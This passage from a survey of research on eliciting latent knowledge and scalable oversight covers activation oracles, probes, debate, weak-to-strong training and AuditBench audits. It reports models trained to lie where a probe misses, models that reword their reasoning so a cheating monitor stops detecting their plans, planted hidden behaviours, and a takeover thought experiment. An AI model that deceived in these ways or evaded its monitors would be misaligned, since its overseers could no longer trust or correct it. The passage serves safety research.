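- Questions about the hidden instructions behind a conversation, such as what tone the assistant should take. The people who built the data knew the answers because they had set the instructions.
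- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing data sets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- Requests to predict the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from, where the text itself supplies the answer.

Only a small part of this training concerns truth, and that part uses statements that people had already checked. An oracle could therefore learn to report what a well-informed person would say.

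Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. In one test, each of 20 models had a secret word that it hinted at but never said. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another, models followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret, however, the oracle did worse than a method that used only text, in which the model completed a sentence that began "The secret is".

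An oracle can also succeed for the wrong reason, by reconstructing the original text from the activations and then answering as anyone who had read that text would. Researchers call this text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names it as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. An oracle that does this is in effect a human simulator, except that it has to recover the evidence first.

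The secret words guard against this because they appear nowhere in the text. Another test by Karvonen and colleagues does too. They taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. Oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The models themselves could answer over 80% of such questions when they were open-ended, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the facts may not have been firmly stored in the activations.

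In these tests, the oracle revealed secrets that an evaluator would not have learned from the model's replies alone. But the secrets were single words and simple facts that researchers had planted, and the oracle only had to name them. It was also not trained to express doubt, so it usually gives an answer whether or not it has found one, and an owner who asked it about the diamond could not tell a correct reading from a guess.

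*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes partial remedies, including better conversational data and activations from several layers at once. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better version of the task that needs no labels.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (July 2026) looked for the activations that a model can turn into words, instead of training a reader on questions and answers. The title refers to a theory of human consciousness, which holds that a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest goes on automatically. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of reading a sentence without noticing the circuits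 that adjust one's posture.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's effect on what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. An activation that tends to make a word more likely counts as "poised to verbalize" the concept, even if the model does not say it this time. Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) locates these representations in a band of the model's middle layers. Mallen and colleagues' probes also followed the truth best in middle layers, though the two experiments looked for different things.

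The lens relies on the connection between a model's activations and its own words. It needs no human labels for truth, so an evaluator's mistakes cannot enter through the labels, as they can with a trained probe. In the vault example, the concept of a screen or a theft might show up in the predictor's activations even if the reporter said the diamond was safe, which would give the owner a reason to investigate.

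But a model can be ready to mention something it doesn't believe. A model that simulates an evaluator has to represent what she would say, so "diamond" and "safe" could be just as ready for use as "theft". The lens would show the owner all these concepts without showing which the model treats as fact and which as the evaluator's opinion. The lens also covers only what the model can readily put into words. ARC's hardest cases involve knowledge with no simple counterpart in human language, and a predictor could use that knowledge in processing that it can't verbalize.

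## How separate the two approaches are in practice

Most probes and activation oracles learn from labels that people supply, so better evaluators could improve them too. To classify a method, it helps to ask where its labels come from and whether it uses only the model's answers or also the internal computation that produces them.

| Method | Source of labels | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | A judge who has heard both sides | Answers and arguments |
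| Supervised probe | People, on questions they can answer | Activations |
| Contrast-consistent search | None to find a direction, some to decide which end means "true" | Activations |
| Label-free fine-tuning | The model itself | The probabilities it gives to answers |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker model in place of people | Answers |

Only debate clearly belongs to one approach, strengthening evaluators. A supervised probe examines the model's activations, but the quality of its labels depends on the evaluator, who could use debate to improve them. Label-free fine-tuning and weak-to-strong training both try to bring out knowledge that the evaluator lacks, which is the aim of ELK, but neither examines activations. Burns and colleagues deliberately kept the evaluator's judgement weak in their experiment.

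Contrast-consistent search comes closest to doing without evaluators, but Mallen and colleagues still used labelled examples to decide which end of its direction meant "true". They also tried probes with random weights and found that reasonably accurate ones were fairly common once they had used labels to make the same choice. Some of the method's apparent success may therefore come from this use of labels.

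Mallen and colleagues present ELK as a form of scalable oversight, not as a rival to strengthening evaluators. Scalable oversight covers methods that help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, including amplification and debate. These methods all start from an AI that knows a great deal but whose behaviour people cannot trust.

On this view, a probe gives the evaluator one more source of evidence. Mallen and colleagues point out that it can help even if it is no more accurate than her other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose an evaluator with AI assistants misses 10% of faked vault videos and a probe misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% get past both. But if the probe has learned to track what she would believe, it misses everything she misses, and 10% still get through.

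Their test of anomaly detection also drew on both approaches. For every question, they combined the outputs of probes on all the model's layers into a profile. They then measured how far each new profile was from the profiles of easy questions with Alice in the prompt, which the model answered truthfully. This separated hard questions with Bob in the prompt from those with Alice with a score of 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. The detector needed no examples of untruthful answers, but someone had to decide which cases to trust. An evaluator with better assistance could check more cases, which would give the detector a wider range of normal behaviour to learn from.

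### ARC's advice for a developer in a hurry

ARC argued that stronger evaluators would not solve ELK in the worst case, but its emergency plan still includes them. Christiano and colleagues would push debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as far as possible to improve people's understanding. They would also train many reporters and heed a report of tampering from any of them.

The reporters should differ as much as possible. ARC would train some with a penalty on computation time, some with a penalty on complexity, and some with several penalties at once. Some would learn from a small set of extremely careful labels, and others from labels by people who might make different mistakes. Skilled labellers would write tricky cases, which should catch more bad reporters when the labellers also have AI assistance. ARC would also keep some of this data from the predictor, so that it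 could not reliably predict what the evaluators could do.

The rule is to listen to a single dissenting reporter because reporters are most likely to fail by behaving like human simulators. If one reports a theft that no person would have noticed, it has probably drawn on the predictor's latent knowledge. The rule also lets developers experiment freely, because a change that accidentally favours the human simulator spoils only one reporter.

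Suppose each of ten reporters notices 30% of the thefts that people would miss. If their misses are independent, at least one reporter notices about 97% of these thefts. But if all ten simulate the same evaluator, they notice none of them. False alarms also add up. If each reporter independently raises one on 5% of safe plans, an owner who rejects every flagged plan will reject about 40% of safe plans.

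ARC warns that the reasoning fails if developers train any reporter to say alarming things, or make reporters different for its own sake, because a random alarm would then look the same as a real one. Christiano and colleagues think the combined approach might work for ordinary mismatches between a predictor's concepts and a person's, but they expect it will almost certainly fail for large models that do their own internal optimisation.

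### Debates that end with a question to the model

In an ordinary debate, the judge has to be able to check the last small claim herself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the debate could instead end with a question that the model can answer. Their example is a debate between two powerful AI systems about which of two possible future selves a person should trust with her next decision. Each debater defends its predictions by using a solution to ELK to question the model that made them.

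The vault's owner could use the same arrangement to compare two plans. One debater claims that the second plan corrupts the camera, the other denies it, and they narrow the dispute to whether the camera shows the real room at two o'clock. Neither the owner nor her assistants can tell from the video, so they ask the reporter. A direct translator's answer would settle the dispute, but a human simulator would give the answer the owner already believed, and her mistake would then be used as evidence in the debate.

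ELK would also need methods that strengthen evaluators. Narrow elicitation supplies answers to plain questions, but a complicated plan raises thousands of them, and the owner has to know which ones matter and how to weigh the answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore want AI assistants to help find the important considerations. They also propose an AI critic that warns evaluators about possible labelling errors. A sufficiently clever critic might persuade people to doubt anything, and they hope that debate or amplification would guard against that.

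ARC's larger plan for aligning AI uses both approaches in sequence. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with Cakey, an imaginary AI that developers reward for baking delicious cakes. Once Cakey is clever enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes full marks. To benefit from Cakey's knowledge without relying on Cakey, developers would first search for instructions that let a person with AI assistance bake equally good cakes. The best instructions might involve running a physics simulation that the person cannot interpret. ELK would connect that simulation to things she understands, such as whether people are alive. She and her AI assistants would then score possible futures, and developers would train a new AI on the scores. ARC considers every step uncertain and thinks much of the difficulty lies in ELK.

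### What weak-to-strong training could add

Jan Leike worked on both recursive reward modelling and OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment. His blog post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* argues that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but that developers will probably use both. Assisted evaluation supplies better labels on tasks that people can judge with help. Weak-to-strong training is meant to get the model to generalize from those labels to tasks where help is unavailable. Leike's examples are tasks as hard to judge as to do, tasks with very little training data, and situations that differ from those in training.

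The post lists eight ways to combine the two approaches. In one, people with AI assistants compare a model's outputs, and developers use weak-to-strong methods to train their most capable model to predict these preferences. That model then serves as the reward model for other systems. In another, people judge a set of debates, and a strong model learns to extend their verdicts to new debates. Developers could also keep the methods separate and use one to check the other. For example, they might train a model with assisted evaluation, then score it with a reward model trained on unaided human labels.

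EleutherAI, a group that does open research on language models, likewise expects progress on weak-to-strong methods to help scalable oversight where human supervision is imperfect. Scalable oversight could also help weak-to-strong methods, because evaluators with assistance make fewer errors for a student model to copy. However, the student may still learn the better-informed evaluator's views instead of the truth.

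Leike calls using weak-to-strong training on uncheckable tasks a "leap of faith on generalization" and says he is not a fan of it. A superhuman model would probably understand when developers were taking this leap, so that would be a natural moment for it to turn on them. He also notes that nobody had yet studied whether a reward model trained this way would stay reliable when another system searched for outputs it scored highly. The search in the vault poses the same threat to a reporter.

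Leike roughly estimates how much each method might contribute. The target is a model with up to about 10,000 times the effective training computation of a human-level one, a figure he describes as an educated guess with wide error bars. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and the fact that judging work is easier than doing it might cover another factor of 10 to 100. That leaves a factor of 10 to 100 for assisted evaluation and other techniques.

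His post treats interpretability as one of several consistency checks. A model's answers should agree with what researchers find inside it, with its own critiques, with its answers to rephrased versions of the same question, and with the answers of copies trained on human labels. Each check makes lying harder, so a model that passes enough of them must be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar". But checks add less protection if they fail in the same cases. Copies trained on human labels may all simulate the labelers, and will then agree that the diamond is there even when it is gone. Evidence from activations is more useful here, if the researchers interpreting it did not rely on the same labels.

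### Lie detectors that help to label the training data

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) combined the two approaches in one training procedure. They built about 65,000 examples, each with a system prompt that gives a model some facts, a user's question about them, one truthful reply, and one reply that contradicts the facts. In one example, a company's app has shown unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened.

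The procedure imitates a developer who can afford only a little careful checking:

1. Careful labellers mark 5% of the examples as truthful or deceptive.
2. Developers train a linear probe on the model's activations to recognise the deceptive replies.
3. Cheaper labellers, who prefer a lie if they don't notice it, compare the remaining pairs of replies. The probe flags suspected lies for a careful labeller to review.
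4. Developers train the model on the resulting preferences.

No real people took part in the comparisons. A formula produced them from a reward of 2 for a lie that the probe missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught. If t is the reward for the truthful reply and d the reward for the deceptive one, then

P(labeller prefers the truth) = e^t / (e^t + e^d)

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth about 73% of the time, so the model's best policy is still to lie whenever the probe will miss it. Cundy and Gleave wanted to know whether training would produce that policy.

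The outcome depended heavily on the training algorithm. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question and learns from their scores, so it can discover new kinds of reply. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns only from the pairs that already exist. Three of their trained models show the contrast:

| Algorithm | Share of lies that the probe caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's replies that were lies |
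|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

When the probe detected fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained with GRPO lied in the overwhelming majority of replies. Those trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, and their rate of lying rose gradually as the probe got worse.

If the probe catches a fraction c of all lies, a lie chosen at random earns 2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c on average. This is more than the 1 earned by telling the truth only if c is below one third. GRPO models that lied when the probe caught 57% of the lies in the data must therefore have found the kinds of lie it tends to miss, and their replies evaded it almost every time. The probe read the original model's activations, not those of the model in training, so the trained model evaded it by changing what it wrote.

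A third condition was how far training let the model move from its starting point. GRPO includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, which here started out fairly honest. When the probe detected about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies. When the probe detected about 90%, the penalty mattered much less.

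The probe reads internal computation, but it affects the model being trained only through the labels. In the earlier argument's terms, the developer has a stronger evaluator, and a model that simulates that evaluator still earns the most reward. Cundy and Gleave note that giving labellers an alarm based on a probe is effectively the same procedure.

They recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, an algorithm that explores little, a strong penalty for diverging from an honest reference model, and separate monitoring that is not used in training. Many of the deceptive GRPO models' lies scored below the probe's threshold but well above truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

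It is unclear whether the good results would hold in larger models. Probes become more accurate as models grow, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed. Developers of reasoning models have been using weaker penalties for departing from the reference model. The experiments also used only one dataset, and models of at most eight billion parameters that had already been trained to be honest.

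Cundy and Gleave compare their results with two earlier experiments. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman used a probe for flattery to help select among several candidate answers, which reduced flattery. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. The model's reasoning changed so that the monitor no longer detected those plans. Written reasoning is hard to classify with the two questions, because it reveals some of the model's computation but training can also shape it.

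### Audits with and without access to the inside

Developers can also use internal evidence to examine a finished model without training on that evidence. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps an auditor. It used 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. The copies were trained using four combinations of methods.

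The auditor was another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each test, it could chat with the model and use one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% by using another AI to write many varied prompts and collect the replies, without looking inside the model. One of them built on a technique from earlier work on hidden objectives by Samuel Marks and colleagues. This technique elicits latent knowledge without reading activations by having the model write the user's next message instead of its own, since a model may reveal things in that role that it has learned to withhold as an assistant.

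Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from fictional documents and had the weaker training against confession. Average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% for these models, but hardly changed for models that had learned from example conversations. Activation oracles were among the better of these tools. Trying to push the model's activations towards honesty lowered success to 22.3% overall.

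Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the auditor. Sometimes the auditor used the tool too little, and sometimes it failed to separate useful evidence from noise or to turn the evidence into a correct guess. Reading activations therefore doesn't remove the need for a capable evaluator, because the evaluator still has to work out what the readings mean. A stronger auditor might gain more from the same tools.

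The results may also depend on how researchers make their test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that training a model narrowly to show one behaviour can damage its other abilities. They used DPO to retrain 80 models from an earlier set, keeping the same hidden decision rules. On a conversation test, the originals had achieved 85.7% of the untouched model's score, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from that model's.

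The logit lens turns a middle layer's activations into likely next words. It tended to become better at revealing the rule when retraining restored more of a model's general ability. In a second set of 19 models, the lens again worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge. These are correlations, but they suggest that some failures of internal tools come from damage to the test model.

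The logit lens gave little benefit in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues checked their models for unintended behaviour and for damage to instruction-following, but Wang and colleagues recommend broader tests. Training can also distort results in the opposite direction, because narrow training sometimes leaves obvious traces in the activations that make a planted behaviour easier for a tool to find than one that arose naturally.
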